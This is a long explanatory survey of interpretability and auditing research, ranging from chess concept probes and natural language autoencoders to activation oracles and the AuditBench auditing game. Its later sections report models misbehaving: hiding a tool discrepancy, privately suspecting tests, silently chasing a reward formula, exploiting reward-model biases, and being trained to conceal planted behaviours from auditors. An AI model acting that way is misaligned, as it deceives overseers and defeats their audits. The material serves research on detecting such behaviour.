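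In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked a pawn move, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster missed this combination of the two.

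Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what this puzzle shares with others based on the same concept. But the grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. People may therefore be able to use a concept that nobody can describe. That would help chess players, but it would be much less useful to an auditor, who has to explain to others what the model was doing.

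### When probes stop finding human concepts

A second chess study seems to show foreign concepts replacing human ones as a model approaches its decision. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) examined a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers trained probes to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre. In early layers, the best probes were right up to about 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%. Guessing between two equally common answers would give 50%. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

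The falling accuracy is weak evidence for that conclusion. The probes stopped finding the human concepts, but concepts that people lack need not have replaced them. The model may no longer need the human concepts, because once it has used control of the centre to choose a move, it only has to represent the move. Similarly, the last layers of a lending model might represent little except "refuse", even if ordinary concepts such as debt had led to the refusal.

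The model may also have kept the concept in a form that the probes couldn't read. Suppose c is 1 if White controls the centre and −1 otherwise, and s is 1 if it is White's turn and −1 if it is Black's. An early layer stores c and s separately, so a linear probe can read c directly. A later layer stores these two numbers instead:

h₁ = c × s
h₂ = s

Multiplying h₁ by h₂ always recovers c, so no information about c is lost. But no linear probe on h₁ and h₂ gets more than three of the four combinations of c and s right, even though c is the same human concept as before.

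A more flexible probe could in principle find such encodings. Lomasov and colleagues tried one that read the activations at every position in the input, but it did worse than the simpler probes. It was right about knight outposts (squares where a knight is safe from enemy pawns) 62% of the time, compared with 84% for the best simple method. Since the flexible probe had more information, it probably had too few training examples. The low scores in deep layers may therefore partly reflect the limits of the probes.

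Human concepts don't always fade near the output. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the AlphaZero study, used concepts from the same collection of test positions and found that they held 90–92% of the time near AlphaZero's output. The two studies used different models and scoring methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model evidently doesn't have to lose these concepts to play well.

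Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order. Their best accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They take the drop as a sign that the model had memorised patterns instead of understanding the concept. That may be partly right, since the model also plays Chess960 much worse.

### Familiar quantities in unfamiliar forms

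Some model internals look foreign until someone finds the right description. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Their network did this on a clock with 113 hours by turning addition into rotation around a circle.

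On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle:

9 → (cos 270°, sin 270°) = (0, −1)
5 → (cos 150°, sin 150°) = (−0.87, 0.5)

It then multiplies these values together, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

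The result, (0.5, 0.87), is the point at 60°, which is 2 on the clock. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87. To widen the gap, the network repeats the calculation at other speeds. If each hour is 150° instead of 30°, the correct answer still scores 1 but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number.

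The network used five such speeds. When the researchers removed those five, its accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. A formula based on the five speeds explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Few people would think of adding whole numbers with trigonometry, but this description of the network's method is short, accurate and easy to check.

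A description that fits one network may not fit another that does the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different circuits, and looks for a more abstract description that covers them all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds the circular representation in two-layer networks too, and studies how training produces it.

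Large language models use similar geometry to keep track of line length, which the J-lens mostly missed. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents line length. In one example, the limit was 50 characters per line and Haiku had used 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed 10 with its space and full stop, so Haiku started a new line.

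To do this, Haiku must compare the number of characters so far with the width of the line. It represents both as positions on curves that twist through about six dimensions of the residual stream. A circle gives a simplified picture. Suppose an arrow turns by 2° for each character, so that a width of 50 is at 100° and a count of 45 is at 90°. An attention component (a head) turns the count arrow by a further 10° and measures how well it matches the width arrow:

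match = cos(2° × (width − count − 5))

The match is perfect when five characters remain, whatever the line width, and falls to 0.64 when 30 remain. If Haiku stored the character count and line width as plain numbers and multiplied them, the product would keep growing with the count and wouldn't show when the limit was near. Haiku combines several heads with different offsets because one head alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

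The researchers tested this account by moving the count to other points on the curve, which changed where Haiku broke the line. They also noticed that some of the heads involved respond to "@@", a marker used in lists of changes to computer code. As the account predicted, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose disrupted the line breaks, much as an optical illusion distorts a person's sense of length.

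Gurnee and colleagues failed at first because they trained probes to find the wrong quantities. They made progress only after a relative of the sparse autoencoder gave them features that were each active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. Even then, they couldn't tell what many of the features did until they tested them on text with controlled line lengths. A team at the company T-Tech looked for the same structure in open models and reported in *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* that automatic labels often miss what such features do in counting. An auditor who relied on those labels could easily mistake a character counter for something stranger.

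In both cases, the researchers could vary the quantity and watch the activations change because people already know what a sum is and how to count letters. Gurnee and colleagues describe their success as an existence proof, not a general recipe, and expect the approach to be harder to apply to concepts that can't be laid out on a scale. It would be difficult to do the same for a concept like "unfair", and even more difficult for one nobody has thought of.

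### New words for a model's concepts

If a model has a concept that people lack, people will need a way to refer to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words. They think even apparently shared concepts differ between people and models. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

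Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if existing words could describe anything at enough length. Long descriptions are hard to use, they say, and it would be hard to talk about houses if people had to explain what a house is every time they mentioned one. A word can also be combined with others, as in "houseboat". They concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. A new word helps only if the concept is just beyond what people already know, so that they can learn it with some help. This is why Schut and colleagues tested their chess concepts on champions.

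Hewitt's team also developed neologism learning, a way to teach such words to a model. They add a new word, with its own vector, to the model's vocabulary. They then show the model requests such as "Give me a [new word] answer" with suitable replies, and adjust only the new word's vector until the model tends to produce replies of that kind. The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

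Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found that a model can often explain a word it learned in this way. They trained a word in Google's Gemma 3 4B on deliberately wrong answers. When they asked what the word meant, Gemma described answers showing a complete lack of understanding, although it had never seen a definition.

A model's explanation might be invented, so the researchers replaced the new word in the request with the explanation and checked whether the model behaved in the same way. They scored the result as follows:

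score = (new result − usual result) / (result in training examples − usual result)

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for a word meaning "single-sentence" averaged 1.2, so answers averaging about 2 sentences would score 98%. The table gives scores for some of the concepts, using the new word, a long description based on Gemma's explanations, and the best one-word synonym Gemma suggested.

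| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did well on average, but a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compiled each one from Gemma's answers to 12 questions. Those answers sometimes displayed the behaviour as well as describing it, so Gemini may have identified some patterns from the behaviour rather than from Gemma's descriptions of it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like".

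An explanation can also pass the test and still mislead people. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, although the synonym had looked like a mistake. The same request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, cutting the median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. An auditor who read that a model's concept meant "lack" would have an accurate description of its effect on the model but would not understand what the concept meant.

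People came up with all seven concepts in the table and described each one to a language model to produce the training examples. Another test came closer to a machine's own concept. The researchers trained a new word on answers that a stronger Gemini model rated as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Gemma had learned something about Gemini's preferences that people would struggle to state, but the test did not measure whether Gemma could explain it.

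An auditor could try the same method on a set of unexplained loan refusals by training a word on them, asking the model what the word means, and testing the answer. The word would capture something sufficient to reproduce the refusals, but that might not be what caused them. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's summary of this research, adds that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

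### Concepts these searches would miss

Each of these methods is more likely to find concepts that people can grasp. Nanda's and Gurnee's teams studied quantities they already understood, and Hewitt's team mostly chose the concepts in advance. The AlphaZero search was more open, but it was limited to simple directions that an earlier version of the program could learn from examples. A concept that depended on a complicated combination of activations, or that took millions of examples to learn, would probably have failed the first filter.

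We can't estimate how common such concepts are from the rejected candidates. A direction might have failed because it was noise or applied to only one position, and the filter doesn't distinguish these cases from a concept too difficult to teach. The five chess concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve don't help either, because each player had only about four puzzles per concept before studying and four after.

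Measuring what the known concepts leave out might be more useful. Researchers could build a chess program that uses only ideas people can state, and see how much weaker it is than AlphaZero. A small gap would suggest that any concepts people lack hardly matter to AlphaZero's play, but a large one could come either from such concepts or from thousands of special cases that are each easy to understand.

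Chess players can use an engine without knowing whether it has concepts they lack. Carter observes in *The Legibility Problem* that people trust chess engines whose moves make no sense to them, because the engines are clearly better players. A lender's auditor can't rely on a model's track record in the same way, because whether a loan refusal was fair depends partly on the reasons for it.

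## Telling true explanations from plausible ones

To judge whether a loan refusal was fair, an auditor needs to know what caused the model to refuse the loan. An explanation of the model's internals can be clear, detailed and consistent with everything the auditor knows, and still be wrong. Some interpretability methods produce convincing explanations even for networks that have learned nothing.

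### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 spots and a 5% false alarm rate, about 500 would seem to respond by chance.

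*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar false positives in neural networks. Probes trained on the activations of BERT, an early language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, at every layer. But when the researchers replaced BERT's weights with random numbers and trained new probes, these did well too. They compared the real BERT with 100 randomised copies, and the probe results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer.

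A random network can pass such a test because its input already contains the answer. The network still gives each word its own vector, so a review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "superb", and the probe learns the difference from labelled examples. Likewise, a probe that detects ethnicity in a lending model may only be picking up the applicant's surname, in which case it would show the auditor nothing about what the model had worked out.

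The proposed remedy is to run the same method on randomised copies of the model and see how often they do as well:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 3 of 100 randomised copies match the real model, p is about 0.04. Some well-known findings partly pass this check. BERT's middle layers identified parts of speech better than the randomised copies did, but its other layers did not. In Pythia, a small language model, probes predicted the locations of named places better from the final layers than from randomised ones, but the word vectors entering the first layer already contained much of this geographic information.

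Sparse autoencoders can produce false positives too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study in which Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still found features that looked interpretable. Features from trained models may be genuine, but a readable label is not enough to show that.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Another problem is that more than one explanation may fit a network that has learned its task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to check every possibility. It had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and had learned to output 1 if exactly one input was 1.

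A network can compute the same decisions in several ways, with different steps in between. Suppose a lender flags applications that lack exactly one of two documents. A network could check that at least one is missing and that they aren't both missing. Or it could check whether only the first is missing and whether only the second is missing, and flag the application if either is true.

Méloux and colleagues tested every possible subset of the network with the rest deleted, and found 85 subsets, or circuits, that still gave the right answer every time. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps, such as "both inputs are 1", that were consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, or about 45,500 in all, most of them incompatible with one another.

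They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate methods and looking for neurons that could be carrying out each step. To test a match, they copied those neurons' activations from one input to another and checked whether the output changed as the method predicted. Similar evidence persuaded researchers that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out "Texas" before "Austin". In the small network, 159 matches passed perfectly, including matches for both methods.

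Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Looking for the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one either. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different. But they think anyone who believes this should have to show it.

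A network with spare capacity can do the same job in two places, which makes explanations harder to test. Suppose components A and B of a lending model both become active when an applicant lives in a certain postcode, and the model refuses the loan if either is active. An auditor who switches off only one of them sees no change in the decision. These results are consistent with the model relying on A, on B, or on both.

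A better experiment can separate them. The auditor takes an applicant from another postcode and switches A on. The model refuses, which rules out the explanation that uses only B. Switching on B instead rules out the explanation that uses only A. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses an abstract version of this example to show that extra experiments can remove explanations but never add any. But in a real model, nobody knows in advance which experiments they will need.

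Rival explanations matter only when they disagree about something the auditor cares about. If one explanation attributes a loan refusal to income and another to ethnicity, the auditor can't tell whether the lender broke the law. Published research has had similar disagreements. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study eventually found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want a shared public record of critiques and failed replications, so that outsiders can see which claims have held up.

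### Natural language autoencoders

Circuits and features still leave someone to put the result into words. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that writes the explanation itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The describing model receives an activation h and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The rebuilding model sees only the description and tries to recover the activation:

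h → describing model → z → rebuilding model → ĥ

The describing model and the rebuilding model both start as copies of the model under study. The activation h goes into the describing model's prompt in place of a word's vector, and the model then writes text as usual. The rebuilding model keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description, and a final learned step converts its last activation into ĥ.

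Untrained copies produce nonsense, because they have never received an activation from a middle layer in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many passages of text and asked it to describe what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the two copies on these descriptions and the matching activations. This taught the describing model to write readably, but the descriptions it learned from were only Opus's guesses.

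The main training then used no examples of good descriptions. The describing model writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write those with a high reward:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

In practice, the researchers rescaled this reward and added a penalty for drifting too far from the original style. Meanwhile, the rebuilding model learns to make better use of the descriptions. Progress is measured by the fraction of variance explained:

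FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0.7 means the error is 30% of what it would be if the rebuilding model always guessed the average. Initial training reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions also became more informative, although the reward didn't require it. On five tests with known answers, other models inferred more from later descriptions than from early ones, for example about a user's occupation. This held for all three Claude models the researchers tried, but some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on a set of classification questions rose only from 83% to 86%.

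The two models might have developed a private code that only looked like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The rebuilding model did only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. In some early runs that skipped the initial training, the text turned to gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving.

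### What the descriptions found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. But the descriptions referred to Russian well before the vodka came up, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" made no difference. The model seemed to persistently represent the user's real first language as Russian. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

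In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model wrote its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported the claim that the model had worked out the answer early, since features for numbers ending in 91 were active while it was still reading the question.

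The method also picked up suspicions that the model didn't express. In a version of the blackmail scenario, one description of Opus 4.6's activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", but its written reasoning didn't mention this suspicion. The researchers then described the activations at 50 random points in each transcript from 16 evaluations and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. In 10 of the evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness of being tested by this measure. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

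Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect its beliefs. The measure rose when they added a direction for test awareness to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions respond to something like suspicion, but the percentages have no absolute meaning, because checking 100 points in each transcript would have produced higher ones.

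Finally, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the tool to an AI agent and asked it to investigate a model with a deliberately hidden flaw. The model, like one in the J-lens tests, had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models. Agents with the tool could discover this even without access to the model's training data, but sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help them. The result depended on which layer the tool read. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

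### Why accurate reconstruction doesn't make the words true

The reward depends on whether the rebuilding model can recover the activation, which it can do from false descriptions as well as true ones. Suppose there are only two activations, one for debt and one for chess, and the describing model writes "chess" for the debt activation and "debt" for the chess activation. If the rebuilding model learns to swap them back, it reconstructs both activations perfectly even though every description is wrong.

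*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. The paper compares this to chain of thought, where people also treat text that accompanies a process as a report on it. The initial training makes a complete swap like the one above unlikely, but it doesn't prevent smaller inventions that happen to help.

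If altering a single claim makes the reconstruction worse, that shows only that the rebuilding model uses the claim's wording, so the claim could still be false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines this kind of test and describes cases where the reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims in their own descriptions. They checked statements about the text the model had been reading, because these are easy to verify. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Claims about the general subject were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring words. On average, deleting true claims made the reconstruction worse than deleting false ones did, but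 the difference was too noisy to be used to identify individual errors. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each autoencoder description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. But another model, shown only a description, picked the passage's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

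One of their examples helps explain how both can be true. The source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead. All three are wrong, but they show that the text is about someone's real name, and two of them resemble "Grizzell". A rebuilding model could use such clues, but an auditor who took them literally would get the singer's name wrong.

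A correct claim about the model's own thoughts, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, could count as unsupported because the source text can't support it. The figures therefore don't mean that three-quarters of what the descriptions convey about the model is false. Still, the tool is so often wrong about things anyone can check that its uncheckable claims deserve little trust.

More training may not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as the reconstruction improved.

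They suggest changing the reward, which can give the describing model no credit for a true and useful statement. For example, an activation might be equally likely to point up, down, left or right, always with length 1. Without a description, the rebuilding model might as well guess "left". Its squared error is 0, 2, 2 or 4 depending on the true direction, which averages 2. A description that says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the error is now 0 or 4, which also averages 2, so the reward does not increase.

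In their version, Flow-NLA, the rebuilding model also receives a blurred copy of the activation and has to remove the blur. If the blurred copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" identifies the original direction as right, so the describing model is rewarded for using it. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness, and invented claims increased less than before. It doesn't reward truth directly, though, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that unsupported wording can still be rewarded.

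The method can also correctly identify facts that researchers know but the text doesn't reveal. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied it to models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and had the describing model put the difference into words. This revealed the secret word for most of the models. An auditor could use the same approach to find out what extra training had changed.

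### Models that answer questions about activations

An auditor who already suspects something may prefer to ask an activation oracle, a language model that takes an activation and a question, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", and answers in words. Researchers train the oracle on activations from conversations in which they know the answer, for instance because they gave the model under study a secret instruction.

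An oracle trained on cases that people understand may not stay truthful on cases they don't, like the reporter in the Alignment Research Center's vault example. A natural language autoencoder avoids this problem because its main training needs no labels, but its reward doesn't require its explanations to be true.

A question can also suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle can answer yes because it sounds plausible. A describing model that mentions Russian unprompted provides better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple changes in wording shifted the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently invented a reason involving memorable brand names. The researchers found such inventions harder to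 spot than those in open-ended descriptions. They caution that their minimal training recipe probably made both faults worse.

### Editing an explanation to test it

If a description is true, changing what it describes should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyme. Opus 4.6 had read a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model was already planning to finish the next one with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description and the carrots with cheese. They ran both versions through the rebuilding model and added the difference to the model's activation:

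h → h + α‖h‖ × (ĥ_mouse − ĥ_rabbit) / ‖ĥ_mouse − ĥ_rabbit‖

When the strength of the edit, α, was high enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. An edit that simply made the word "mouse" more likely would also have produced much the same results, which weakens the test.

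Another experiment avoided this. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activation and edited the activation to match. Odd answers became much more common, and a random edit had less effect. Since neither word appears in the answer, the description had probably captured something about how the model understood its situation. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

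Both experiments support the part of the description that the researchers edited. The rabbit description also quoted verses that were not in the prompt, and those quotations are still wrong even though the edit succeeded.

### Predicting what a changed prompt would do

A broader test is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour in a situation they haven't seen. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran this test in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026) on unexpected behaviour that arose by itself, mostly in response to real users' messages. They sampled 30 responses to each prompt and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out anything surprising. An AI agent then made 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, one at a time, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred after each.

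In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain animation code containing a function that multiplied a random fraction by a number called "max", rounded down, and added a number called "min". With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had misled the model.

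Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a certain edit would substantially change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. A second AI agent, the predictor, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. The table shows the predictor's AUROC on 1,294 claims, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

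| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same with more tool calls, with a second target model, and after a night of automated attempts to find better instructions.

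The predictors did pay attention to the interpretability tools. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel, so Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had noticed that "xqc" appeared only in that setting and had leaned towards the right answer.

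In other cases, the descriptions corrected the predictor's mistakes. In one, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it, and the predictor attributed this error to the surrounding code. The descriptions mentioned the supposed trick at every point and never mentioned decompilers, which suggested a memorised association. Gemma made the same mistake when given the snippet alone. Across all the claims, such successes and failures roughly cancelled out.

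The descriptions' main shortcoming was that they seldom connected a cause with its effect. They usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only three of the 479 claims where the edit did matter. The predictor had to guess at the connection, as it already did from the transcript.

These results also cast doubt on how much the descriptions contributed to the audit of Opus 4.6. Karvonen and colleagues described four of the puzzles from Anthropic's research, including the Russian replies and the ignored calculator, to older Claude models that couldn't have read about the answers. For every puzzle, the models' first three guesses included the published explanation in at least 60% of attempts. An auditor might therefore get the same ideas by asking a chatbot, and would benefit more from a tool that showed which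 idea was right.

Karvonen and colleagues did improve predictions by training models on tens of thousands of these claims about their own behaviour, with the measured results as the answers. Afterwards, the models were much better at judging whether an edit would change their response, including on kinds of prompt that the training hadn't covered. They did about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the transcript alone. However, a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so the trained models were probably not using any special access to their own internals. Training models to explain their behaviour in free text worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

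The test covers only behaviour whose cause is in the prompt. In such cases, an auditor with access to the model can edit the prompt and observe the result without needing an explanation, as with the applicant's postcode. Tools that read activations matter more when no change to the prompt would isolate the cause, for example when an auditor wants to know whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested made a model behave well. Karvonen and colleagues regard the tools' failure on checkable cases as a bad sign for these harder ones. But they allowed the predictors only to read activations, whereas an auditor can also edit them. They ruled out editing because it would have come too close to running the experiment.

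## Whether interpretability tools help auditors find hidden behaviour

An auditor searching for a hidden flaw has a harder task than Karvonen and colleagues' predictors did, because nobody has told the auditor which behaviour to explain. Researchers test tools under these conditions with auditing games. They train a flaw into a model, which is then called a model organism, and see whether investigators who don't know about the flaw can find it.

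Samuel Marks and colleagues took this approach to hidden objectives in 2025. But a handful of flawed models can't show which tools work in general, because a method may work for one flaw and fail for another. By 2026, researchers had built much larger collections of them.

### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, may appear only when the subject comes up.

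The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the assistant had behaved that way, which described the behaviour without demonstrating it. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it. A milder form of this training used only good examples of evasive answers, and a stronger form also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two forms of secrecy training produced 56 models.

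The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and write the model's standing instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

Some of the tools only required running the model on unusual inputs. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. User persona sampling, which Marks and colleagues introduced, has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. All three may bring out information that the model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes varied inputs, and the agent receives all the results together.

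Five other tools used activations. Three read them, using a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens or an activation oracle. The other two steered the model by adding a direction to its activations, and returned the steered answer next to the normal one. One direction came from comparing honest answers with dishonest ones, and the other from comparing openings that drew out confessions with ordinary openings.

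| What the agent had besides chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user persona sampling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the tools that used activations did as well as the scaffolded ones. They helped most on models trained on documents with the milder secrecy training, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. On models with the stronger secrecy training, tools that had helped on easier models often made the agent do worse. Activation oracles and steering with the confession direction were the best of the five, each beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped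 little on any kind of model.

This comparison between looking inside a model and questioning it from outside is not quite fair. The three reading tools worked on activations from 50 generic prompts, while the scaffolded tools wrote new inputs for each investigation, and the agent could give them hints. If a model favours one country only in discussions of foreign policy, its activations on a generic question may not reflect that bias. The varied inputs may explain much of the scaffolded tools' advantage.

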